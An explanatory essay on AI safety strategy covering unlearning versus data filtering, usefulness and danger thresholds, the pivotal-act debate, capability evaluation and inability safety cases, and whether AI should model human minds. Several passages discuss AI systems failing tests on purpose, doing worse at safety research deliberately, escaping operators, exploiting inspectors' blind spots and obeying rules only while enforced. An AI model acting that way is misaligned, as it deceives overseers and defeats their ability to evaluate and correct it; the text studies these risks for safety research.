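Filtering requires developers to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. With machine unlearning, they try to suppress an ability the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two in models with 6.9 billion parameters, using an unlearning method that scrambles the network's internal processing of the unwanted subject. The results were similar on direct tests, with unlearning slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the options were hidden. Both had only minor effects on general abilities. Unlearning also stopped the models from using the unwanted information when a passage supplied it, which filtering could not do.

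The main difference was that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much effort to restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that unlearning is so fragile because models are not organised in a way that lets anyone cleanly cut out one capability after training. The Singapore Consensus similarly notes that unlearning makes models safer but prevents some good uses of what is removed, and that researchers have struggled to make it robust.

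Filtering isn't permanent either. Maiwald and colleagues judge it moderately effective in protein models, but say that people with modest resources and the relevant data could restore nearly all of the lost performance. Restoring it took more resources for larger models, though still not many. Judged by how easily a system could gain the capability it lacks, filtering is a real limit while the developer controls the model, but a weak one once anyone can download and alter it.

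O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the removed subject, using documents written by another model. As the previous section described, such documents can plant beliefs that behave like real knowledge. In this study, the documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

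A newer approach tries to create a separation between capabilities during training instead of looking for an existing one. Developers steer everything a network learns about a risky subject into a small set of its parameters, which they can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run could then yield two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The method can only separate knowledge that the network's other abilities don't depend on. If designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen require the same skill, that skill has to stay in the parameters developers keep.

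## Capability thresholds: useful enough, yet not dangerous

If designing vaccines and designing pathogens take the same skill, developers can't remove one ability and keep the other. They might still build a system with enough of the skill to design vaccines but too little to design pathogens. This is possible only if the usefulness threshold, the least capability a system needs to do a task, is lower than the danger threshold, the least capability it needs to cause a harm. A system below the danger threshold for a harm is passively safe with respect to that harm.

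### One scale and two

Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 measures a system's capability. If a certain task requires 40 and a certain harm requires 60, every system with a capability of at least 40 but below 60 is both useful and passively safe. If the task required 60 and the harm 40, every system that could do the task could also cause the harm.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith calls the gap between the thresholds a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to develop AI safely but not yet able to disempower humanity. His danger threshold depends on the world as well as on the AI. Better computer security and monitoring would raise it, and AI systems could help with both.

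The gap also has to last long enough for people to use it. If capability rises by 10 points a year, it takes two years to go from 40 to 60. If AI systems speed up AI research until capability rises by 80 points a year, it takes three months. Carlsmith isn't sure that a gap exists, and says AIs might become able to disempower humanity before they could help much.

A reader commented on his essay that the single scale is an obvious oversimplification, though acceptable in a toy model. The scale can make the situation look hopeless when it isn't. Suppose instead that a system has two scores from 0 to 10, one for biology and one for computing. It can design a certain vaccine if it scores at least 7 in biology and 2 in computing. It can break into an automated laboratory and use the equipment to make a pathogen if it scores at least 6 in both.

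| Biology | Computing | Can design the vaccine | Can cause the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | No | No |
| 6 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | Yes | No |

A system that scores 8 in biology and 3 in computing can design the vaccine but can't break into the laboratory. If the two scores always rose together, no system would be both useful and safe, because a system would become dangerous at 6 and useful only at 7.

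Whether anyone could build that system depends on how far apart the two skills can be. If training never leaves computing more than one point below biology, a system with 7 in biology has at least 6 in computing and is dangerous. If computing can lag by four points, designers have plenty of room to make the system useful without making it dangerous. Each additional route to the harm shrinks that room. For example, a system with 9 in biology might be able to tell a malicious person what to do, even with no computing skill. The designers would then have to know about this route and keep biology between 7 and 9.

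*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025) extends this picture to many capabilities and calls the region between the thresholds a "Goldilocks Zone". Mateusz conjectures that systems in this zone could safely provide the main benefits of superintelligence. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It would have to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should be bad at persuading people and unable to copy itself to other computers. Such an assistant is much like the system with 8 in biology and 3 in computing.

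Another of his examples, an AI software engineer, works less well. The system would need to be good at software engineering but unable to plant vulnerabilities. Both take the same skill, so it would have to be disposed not to plant them rather than incapable of doing so. Mateusz also excludes alignment research as a whole, because people understand it too poorly to bound a system's effects there, but he would allow bounded systems to do parts of it that people can check.

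Pessimists don't need to assume a single scale either. *The Problem*, an overview of AI risk from MIRI, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range. On that view, uneven systems can exist, but developers will pass through the stage at which these systems are both useful and safe.

### The argument that there is no room

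In *Safe but useless* (2016), Yudkowsky compares the problem to making safety scissors. Scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still injure someone who tries hard enough. Foam rubber around the blades would prevent that, but then the scissors couldn't cut paper. They might still cut clay, which helps only if somebody has an important use for cut clay.

His equivalent in AI is an extremely intelligent system that only proves theorems. People choose a theorem in advance, and the system, sealed in a box, tries to write a formal proof. A simple program checks the proof, sends out a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and then discards the proof. A 0 means little, because the system could fail on purpose. But if the checker works, people can trust a 1, because the system can't fake a proof. People never read what the system writes, so it has almost no way to manipulate them.

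An oracle can be extremely capable at one thing, tightly limited and probably safe. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* objects that nobody has a plan for saving the world with such an oracle. Agreeing to build only oracles would not solve the problem, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. The page therefore treats describing a limited AI that would make a real difference as an open problem. One possibility it mentions is a system with so few options that people could foresee them all, provided that one of them solved an important problem and people couldn't have found that option themselves.

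Arbital uses "real difference" to mean a very large one. Its article *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for an action that decisively secures a good outcome or makes one much more likely. The definition is deliberately narrow, because almost any research has some arguable connection to the fate of the world. Curing cancer doesn't count, and neither does proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers.

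One of Arbital's examples that does count is an AI that can't model human minds in detail but can build a device to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software, 10,000 times faster than normal. Each researcher would then have more than 27 years to work on alignment in a single day. They might still fail, but they would no longer be in a race. This AI is limited but far from passively safe, because it can design and build molecular machinery.

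Yudkowsky's rule for choosing among such acts, given in *Minimality principle* (2017), is that the first advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next ones from destroying the world six months later. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical steps look. For example, an AI that searches for solutions across every field at once might be more dangerous than one that searches within a single field. Designers could then make the wider search rare, have the AI ask permission for it, and check the results. Following the principle means finding the pivotal act with the lowest usefulness threshold.

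In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that even this lowest threshold lies above the danger threshold. His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips on which people train AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, and describes it as a mild overestimate of the power required. The AI would have to build tiny machines and send them all over the world to find the chips. He argues that if a weak system could do anything as decisive, people could do it now. They can't, partly because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. So they would need a system that can do things they couldn't work out, and he concludes that such a system would not be weak enough to be passively safe.

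The argument assumes that avoiding catastrophe takes a single decisive act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. It also assumes that any system able to carry out such an act is able to cause a catastrophe. If both assumptions are true, no passively safe system can prevent catastrophe. But a critic needs to reject only one of them, and people who accept the second often reject the first.

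Yudkowsky's argument about AI has a gap. People leave some jobs undone because there is too much work, even though they could do each step. For example, programmers can prove that a small program is free of certain flaws, but there are far too few of them to do this for all the software the world relies on. A million copies of a merely competent AI programmer might manage it. Carlsmith suggests that such AI labour could greatly improve computer security everywhere. This wouldn't be a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, because it wouldn't stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. But it would make it harder for that AI to spread, and so raise the danger threshold.

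He also points out that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and haven't found one. This is some evidence that none exists, but few people have looked, and most of them looked for one large act.

### Many modest uses

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. He argues that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger from others by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up the "free energy", or easy opportunities, on which a hostile AI might grow. A hostile AI will find less money and computing power to acquire if other AIs have already taken the profitable trades and fixed the insecure machines.

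Small reductions in risk can add up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and forty separate measures each remove 5 per cent of whatever risk remains. The chance falls to about 6 per cent, although no measure lowers it by more than two and a half percentage points. Arbital would not count any of these measures as pivotal, since it describes raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent as highly desirable but not pivotal. Carlsmith calls this kind of progress a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

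The calculation assumes that the measures work independently and apply to everyone. If one developer ignores all forty, the risk from that developer hardly changes. This is why Yudkowsky repeatedly raises the scenario in which a lab destroys the world six months after a more careful rival builds something safe.

Like Ngo in 2021, Christiano thinks AI will become useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose repairs, at first in small ways. By the time they can double the speed of AI research, he thinks they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would. But it would mean that safety research need not fall behind as AI becomes more capable.

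Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train an AI on millions of cheap, safe tasks and then have it build nanotechnology. Christiano expects developers to train systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine the systems' work in large projects, with many people involved at first. Each system might then stay well below the danger threshold even if the project achieves something no person could. It is harder to say whether the project itself would stay below the threshold.

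Carlsmith considers three main objections to relying on AI labour in this way. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, so they may fail to get useful work even from a system that could do it. A power-seeking system may deliberately do worse at safety research than at other work. A system capable enough to help may already be able to take over. Only the last objection is about the thresholds, but the other two could make a system useless for safety even if it is capable enough and passively safe.

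He also worries that AI systems may become good at making AI more capable well before they become good at making it safe, perhaps because progress in capability is easier to measure. The usefulness threshold would then be higher for safety research than for the capability research that makes safety research urgent.

In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that crossing the danger threshold need not be fatal, particularly for AIs of intermediate capability. An AI that follows instructions only has to turn down the harmful options it actually meets, so it has more room for error than an AI that reshaped the whole future to suit its own values, which would have to be exactly right. He compares the instruction-following AI to an image classifier that is reliable enough for ordinary use, even though odd pictures can fool it in ways they wouldn't fool a person. This is a case for safety by disposition,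 but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to refuse power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives.

Others accept Yudkowsky's claim about AI but don't think a single decisive act is needed. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky's explanation of why nobody has found a weak pivotal act, but thinks that many people and institutions could reach a safe outcome together without one. He thinks this would be safer than one lab planning to do everything alone, because of how other labs and armed forces would react to such a plan, but admits that it would require solving a great many coordination problems. Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* similarly uses the term "AI defense system" instead and leaves its form open. The defence would still need an aligned AI capable enough to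 contribute to it, so it could well need a system above the danger threshold.

### If everyone held back

The usefulness threshold is so high in this debate because a safe AI is supposed to protect the world from unsafe ones. If governments could prevent anyone from building an unsafe AI, a limited AI would only have to be useful for tasks such as designing vaccines or checking software. Coordination can therefore lower the usefulness threshold below the danger threshold without any change in the technology.

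Yudkowsky replies that restraint only delays the danger. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build a dangerous AI. He suggests that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful groups held back together, they would delay the deadline but not remove it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

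Suppose a treaty limits every project to a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous AI would need today. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, a dangerous AI fits within the limit after ten years. If the treaty also slows research so that the requirement halves only every two years, it takes twenty years. Yudkowsky is right that such a treaty would eventually fail unless somebody tightened it. But ten or twenty years is much longer than the six months in his examples, and the treaty could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

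The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Carlsmith sees a case for pausing once AI systems are in the sweet spot, because people could then use them to do a great deal of safety work. He also sees the risk in racing toward dangerous capabilities and promising to stop at the last moment. He reports that, as of early 2024, MIRI's leaders instead wanted to use a long pause to make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. Under that plan, it hardly matters whether AI is capable enough to help with safety work.

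The likelihood of such a treaty is a matter of political judgment. Christiano agrees that it would be hard to stop people from building powerful AI, and notes that countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. But he thinks success is much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances suggests. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader defended Yudkowsky's argument by saying that somebody in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually build a dangerous AI, but added that a treaty would help greatly.

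### Why it is hard to say where a threshold lies

So far, this section has treated each threshold as an exact number, but real thresholds are vague. A developer might say that a model is dangerous if it can "significantly help" someone with "basic" training to make a weapon. Neither "significantly" nor "basic" has an exact cutoff. A company can choose a test score as the threshold, but two reasonable people could choose different scores. This matters little if the usefulness threshold is far below the danger threshold. If the two are close together, the range of reasonable cutoffs may be wider than the gap between them.

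A threshold also applies to a whole system, including its tools. Mateusz distinguishes a model's own capabilities from those of the larger system that contains it. Software that lets a model plan, take notes and use a web browser can make the system much more capable, while a monitor that blocks certain actions makes it less capable. The same model can therefore be below the danger threshold in one company's product and above it in another's. A company that lets people download its model can't know what they will connect it to.

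Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. A different prompt, extra training or a thousand attempts instead of ten may reveal an ability that the tests missed, so a model's best test result shows only that it is at least that capable. Missed abilities affect the two thresholds differently, because a model is useful to its developers only if they can get it to do the work, but it can be dangerous if anyone can get it to cause harm, including a user with a trick the developers haven't thought of, or if it causes harm on its own.

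Skills that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 60 per cent of the time. The whole attack works about 8 per cent of the time. If the model improves to 90 per cent on each step, the attack works 59 per cent of the time. Someone who tracked each step separately would see steady progress on ordinary skills and might not notice that the attack had become more than seven times as likely to succeed.

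Finally, a threshold depends on how often the system has to succeed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a given probability. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks involve software. In November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent time horizon of only 27 minutes.

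METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If we extend the curve through those two points, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about seven seconds, and 10 per cent of the time on tasks of about 200 hours. We shouldn't take either figure literally, because even for the 50 per cent horizon, METR's range ran from under two hours to over twenty. But they show how much the length of task a model can handle depends on the success rate required.

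An AI could be too unreliable at a kind of task to be useful and still be reliable enough at it to be dangerous. A hospital might need 99 per cent reliability before it used an AI without supervision. A thief who can try an attack twenty times unnoticed needs much less. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the thief has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

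An AI can also become useful well before it becomes dangerous. If people can check an answer easily, as they can with a formal proof, a system that is right one time in ten is very useful. An AI that tries to escape may get only one attempt before its operators notice and shut it down, so it would need to be almost certain to succeed. The gap between the thresholds is therefore widest where people can check good work easily and catch bad behaviour the first time.

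Capability is getting harder to measure as models improve. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks long enough for it to fail. Without them, testers can say that a model is above a certain level but not how far above, and a developer needs that upper limit to show that the model is below a danger threshold.

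### The levels developers use

AI companies have to make decisions despite these difficulties, so they describe levels of capability in words and judge whether a model has reached them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, with tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it could invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

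In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, which its system card described as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, less than seven months after the first High launch, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

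"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence and "Critical" describes the model, so the change in August and September doesn't show that Astra became more capable during those weeks. OpenAI may only have learned more about a model that was already above the threshold. Either way, a developer that has to show a model is safe is in much the same position, because it can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability.

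OpenAI still released Astra, but it reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra still has these abilities but won't use them for most people. Its safety against cyber misuse therefore depends on the refusals and on the controls around the model, so the system can no longer be passively safe.

Anthropic's CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons roughly covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

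These statements don't contradict each other, because a model could save a skilled team a great deal of work without enabling the team to make a new kind of weapon. But the judgment depends on what counts as novel and how much help is too much, and no test score can settle either question. Anthropic had already faced this problem under an earlier system of levels in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out.

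### Arguing from inability

As long as a model is well below the danger threshold, its developer can use an inability argument to show that it is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out how this could work for cyber attacks. The developer first lists the ways the model might cause serious harm. For each one, the developer finds smaller tasks the model would have to be able to do and tests the model on them. If the model fails at something the attack requires, even with good tools and people who know how to get the best from it, then it probably can't carry out the attack.

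The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. If the model can't write a working exploit, its goals don't matter for that harm. But the list of routes to harm has to be complete, and the tests have to cover tasks that every attack requires. Testers also have to try as hard as a determined attacker would and leave some margin for better tools invented after release.

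A developer can no longer make this argument once the model crosses the danger threshold, and often loses it earlier. As models pass the easier tests, developers need harder ones, which take longer to design and look increasingly like the real attack. A failed test is also weaker evidence if the model might have failed on purpose. To rule that out, the developer has to show either that the model tried its best or that it couldn't hide its ability, and showing that it couldn't hide its ability is itself an inability argument. One reader of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's checks for hidden bad motives, which rely heavily on the models being unable to cover up such motives. The reader thinks this is becoming less reliable as the models improve.

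A gap between the thresholds is therefore not enough to guarantee safety. In the earlier single-scale example, the usefulness threshold is 40 and the danger threshold is 60. If tests can underestimate a model by up to 15 points, its developer can make the inability argument only if the model scores below 45. If tests can underestimate it by up to 20 points, no model that has shown it can do the task qualifies, even though every model with a true capability between 40 and 60 is passively safe.

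## What an AI must understand to be safe

Once a developer can no longer show that a model is unable to cause some harm, safety depends on how the model uses its abilities, which depends partly on what it understands. People disagree about whether limiting that understanding makes a model safer. Some argue that an AI will cause harm while following instructions if it doesn't understand what counts as harm or what its operators meant. Others argue that an AI is safer if it knows little about people, because it can't manipulate anyone whose mind it can't model.

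### The broom and the cauldron

The earlier example of the sorcerer's apprentice also illustrates the argument for understanding. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) points out that the broom's program bases its score only on whether the cauldron is full. The score leaves out nearly everything else that the apprentice, Mickey Mouse, cares about, such as a dry floor.

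The two faults cause harm together. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 point, and fifty more buckets would raise the probability that it is full from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent. Pouring them gives the broom an expected gain of 0.0005 points, and nothing else affects its score, so it pours them. Now suppose the score deducts 10 points for a flood, and the fifty buckets carry a 1 per cent chance of causing one. The expected loss is 0.1 points, two hundred times the gain, so the broom leaves the buckets alone. But it could still make a leak less likely by tearing up Mickey's books and stuffing them into the cracks, and it will do so for the same tiny gain unless the score also deducts points for damaging books.

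A broom that understood what Mickey wanted could supply the missing terms. Soares therefore favours systems that learn what people value over systems that follow a score someone has written. He argues that the better a system learns, the less precise its designers have to be. He also wants designers to start with limited tasks instead of trying to settle all of morality first.

### An AI that knows little about people

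Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. The name combines "genie", Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders, with a reference to behaviorist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind. Such an AI might understand materials and machines extremely well, and so be capable of some pivotal acts, but it would have trouble working out what to say to its programmers to get its way. It also wouldn't create simulated people detailed enough to suffer.

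The proposal has serious drawbacks. Designers would still have to solve most of the problem of corrigibility. The AI would also have to recognise whenever it was about to model a person, including when it modelled something people had partly affected, which covers most of what happens on Earth. An anonymous commenter on the page adds that developers are unlikely to accept such a loss of ability for safety, and that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on the AI's ignorance of people alone, but a weaker reason to reject that ignorance as a second barrier in case the AI's goals turn out to be wrong.

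*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, gives a reason for keeping an AI ignorant of human psychology, which applies even if the AI has no plan to manipulate anyone. Suppose operators want an AI to design a transport system for a new city. They first test the AI on imaginary cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI that has learned to predict human approval may be better at producing designs that look good than designs that work. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams instead of the subject.

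Inspection can become much less reliable when an AI learns what inspectors look for. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and inspectors pass 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the designs that pass are good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of bad designs that pass to 80 per cent, only 53 per cent of the designs that pass are good, even though the inspectors are just as careful as before.

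Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a plus sign becomes a minus sign in an AI that scores solutions to puzzles, the AI will be bad at puzzles, but the same mistake in an AI that scores human welfare could be catastrophic.

They admit that it is hard to find good uses for an AI that doesn't model people. Even a perfect theorem prover wouldn't by itself produce a good future. Soares makes a similar point about an imaginary box that finds the input that maximizes any given mathematical function. He says he would know how to cause a catastrophe with it but not how to do any good. Keeping an AI ignorant of people also makes it harder to supervise, since an AI that is corrected at every step will learn something about the people correcting it.

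### Whether one system can satisfy both arguments

The two arguments are mostly about different pieces of knowledge.

| What the AI knows | Helps it avoid accidents | Helps it deceive or manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Water ruins books, and people can drown | Yes | Hardly |
| Anyone who wants a full cauldron also wants a dry floor | Yes | Slightly |
| Which results people approve of | Yes | Yes |
| What an inspector checks and overlooks | Rarely | Yes |
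| What would persuade a particular person | Rarely | Yes |

An AI with only the knowledge in the top two rows would largely satisfy both arguments. The arguments conflict most over approval, because it is the most convenient source of information about what people want, but an AI would also need to predict it to fool them. Arbital discusses a compromise in which the AI models its programmers' intentions better than it models other minds, but not well enough to manipulate the programmers.

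Developers could train such a model only if the two kinds of knowledge can be separated. Knowing what someone meant by an order and knowing how they would react to a lie may be as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones. Today's leading models also learn mostly from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected this to make them model people. Filtering out a branch of biology removes a small part of the training data, but nearly every document contains evidence about how people think.

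Alternatively, people could turn the transport problem into targets for travel times, costs and accident rates themselves, and give the AI only those numbers. But then they would face the cauldron problem in full, because an AI that knows nothing about passengers can't notice that the targets leave out noise. An ignorant AI is therefore safest on tasks that people can specify completely, such as proving a stated theorem.

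Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should either model people very well or not at all, and should decide early. If they are right, a partial understanding of people could be the worst option, because the AI might understand people well enough to get a bad design past an inspector but not well enough to know what the inspector would really want.

### Knowing and caring

A confidence trickster may understand his victims' wishes perfectly and still ignore them. Similarly, a broom that knows Mickey wants a dry floor will keep the floor dry only if that knowledge affects what it chooses to do.

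Some well-known thought experiments blur this distinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) recounts Richard Loosemore's reply that an AI would have to use a great deal of context to work out what its programmers meant before it could pass early tests such as stacking blocks and writing a sonnet on request. An AI that ignored context badly enough to take "make people happy" to mean a dopamine drip would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when its programmers wanted it to move a block.

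Sotala accepts this criticism but thinks a problem remains. An AI can harm people without misunderstanding or hating them if it doesn't care about some of the things they value, as builders rarely care about the ants under a new road. Whether it is hard to make an AI care is a separate question. Sotala once believed it was extremely hard, but now defends only the claim that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts. One of his reasons is that an AI might behave well in every test but, once it is much more capable, extend what it has learned in a way most people would reject. Another is that it might learn to follow certain rules only while people can enforce them.

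Language models revived the dispute. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could judge ordinary outcomes much as people do. He took this as evidence against MIRI's earlier writing, which had described human values as very difficult to put into a form a computer could use. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always expected a capable AI to know what people value, and that the difficulty was getting those values into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. Barnett accepted the distinction but thought it was still real progress to have a program people could consult about which outcomes were good.

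The cauldron example supports both of them. GPT-4 could have supplied many of the terms missing from Mickey's score, such as penalties for a flood and for losing his books. But if the broom then searched for the outcome that GPT-4 would rate highest, it might find one that GPT-4 rated highly by mistake. This is Kumar and Garrabrant's inspection problem with a language model as the inspector.

Present systems usually avoid this because they don't search as hard. A language model that controls a robot can fill a container and stop. Those who hold the older view expect this to change when AI systems make plans that people can't check. If they're right, the models' knowledge of human values resolves the worry about what the score leaves out, but not about how hard the system pursues it.

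### Trying to help and being able to

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Christiano separates an AI's motives from its competence. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned assistant who thinks you like apples will buy apples even if you prefer oranges. It might also misunderstand an order, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising you would mind. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but, by Christiano's definition, no more aligned.

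An aligned AI can still be unsafe if it knows too little. A broom that tries to do what Mickey wants but doesn't know that water ruins books will ruin the books. How much it needs to know depends on what it can do. A crude idea of Mickey's wishes can be enough for a broom with one bucket, but not for one that can divert a river. An AI that knows its understanding is poor can also ask before it acts, which is a form of abstention.

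Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) argues that an AI's safety should not depend on its designers having guessed its abilities correctly. The design should stay safe if the AI is stronger than they expected, for example strong enough to find a disastrous shortcut they hadn't thought of. If the AI is weaker than they expected, it may fail at its task, but it should fail harmlessly. The design also should not depend on two parts of the AI being equally strong. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for flaws, a stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

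Judged this way, the two arguments lead to designs with opposite weaknesses. An AI that is safe because it can't model people becomes dangerous if it is clever enough to work out how they think, while one that relies on understanding people becomes dangerous if it understands them less well than its designers believed. Garrabrant's example is an AI that does only what it predicts people would approve of. This works well if its predictions are perfect, but if they are weaker, errors can multiply as predictions build on other predictions, and the AI may end up pursuing an almost random goal.

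### Small errors that add up

Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar design on Arbital in 2015. Christiano proposed taking an AI that works well by consulting a person and replacing most of the person's answers with the AI's predictions of them. He claimed that if the person behaved sensibly, the new system would fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it made an obviously and badly wrong prediction.

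Yudkowsky (2015) agreed that fully accurate predictions would be enough, but he worried about errors that each look reasonable. Suppose that in every round of commands there is a 1 per cent chance that the person would raise a vital objection. The best single guess in each round is that the person won't object, and a system that acts on this guess will be right in 99 per cent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, a real person would have a 63 per cent chance of objecting at least once, but the predicted person would never object.

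The system could instead choose each predicted answer at random, weighted by its probability. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate. If an objection has a 1 per cent chance of coming up in each round but the system estimates 0.1 per cent, the error is less than one percentage point per round, but it lowers the chance that the objection comes up at least once in 100 rounds from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

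Yudkowsky's example was an objection that the person would certainly raise at some point in 100 rounds. He expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would notice by the hundredth round that the objection was overdue. Yudkowsky replied that a system with partial coverage might well miss this. There might also be no final round, just a gradual decline over a million rounds.

Yudkowsky added that a guess can be reasonable even when its error is obvious to a person. In one example, a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which contains white ones. The person finds the mistake absurd, but the AI had no evidence against its guess. Like the learner that had no examples from the narrow band, it was wrong about a case its data did not cover. Yudkowsky took such cases as a reason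 to keep consulting real people.

### What partial understanding could be

Some philosophers treat partial understanding as normal. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), Catherine Elgin argues that understanding comes in degrees and may include falsehoods. Copernicus thought that the planets moved in circles rather than ellipses, but he still understood the solar system better than those who put the Earth at its centre. Jonathan Kvanvig allows false beliefs only about peripheral matters.

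Neither standard measures how dangerous a mistake is. A forager who can identify nearly every mushroom but mistakes one deadly species for an edible one understands mushrooms well by either standard. An AI could likewise understand human interests very well in general but have one fatal gap in its understanding.

We can usually find out how much a person understands by asking a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works and why it may fail for AI. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, that only someone who understands the concept will answer correctly. A language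 model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When judging whether an example fitted, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time (a score of 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing).

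In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. To see how common such inconsistency was, researchers had models produce an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. Some models were far more consistent than others. On a scale where lower scores mean more consistency, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64.

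The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the correct answers were also matters of judgment, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. People might also fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues address this worry with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but testing people would have provided stronger evidence.

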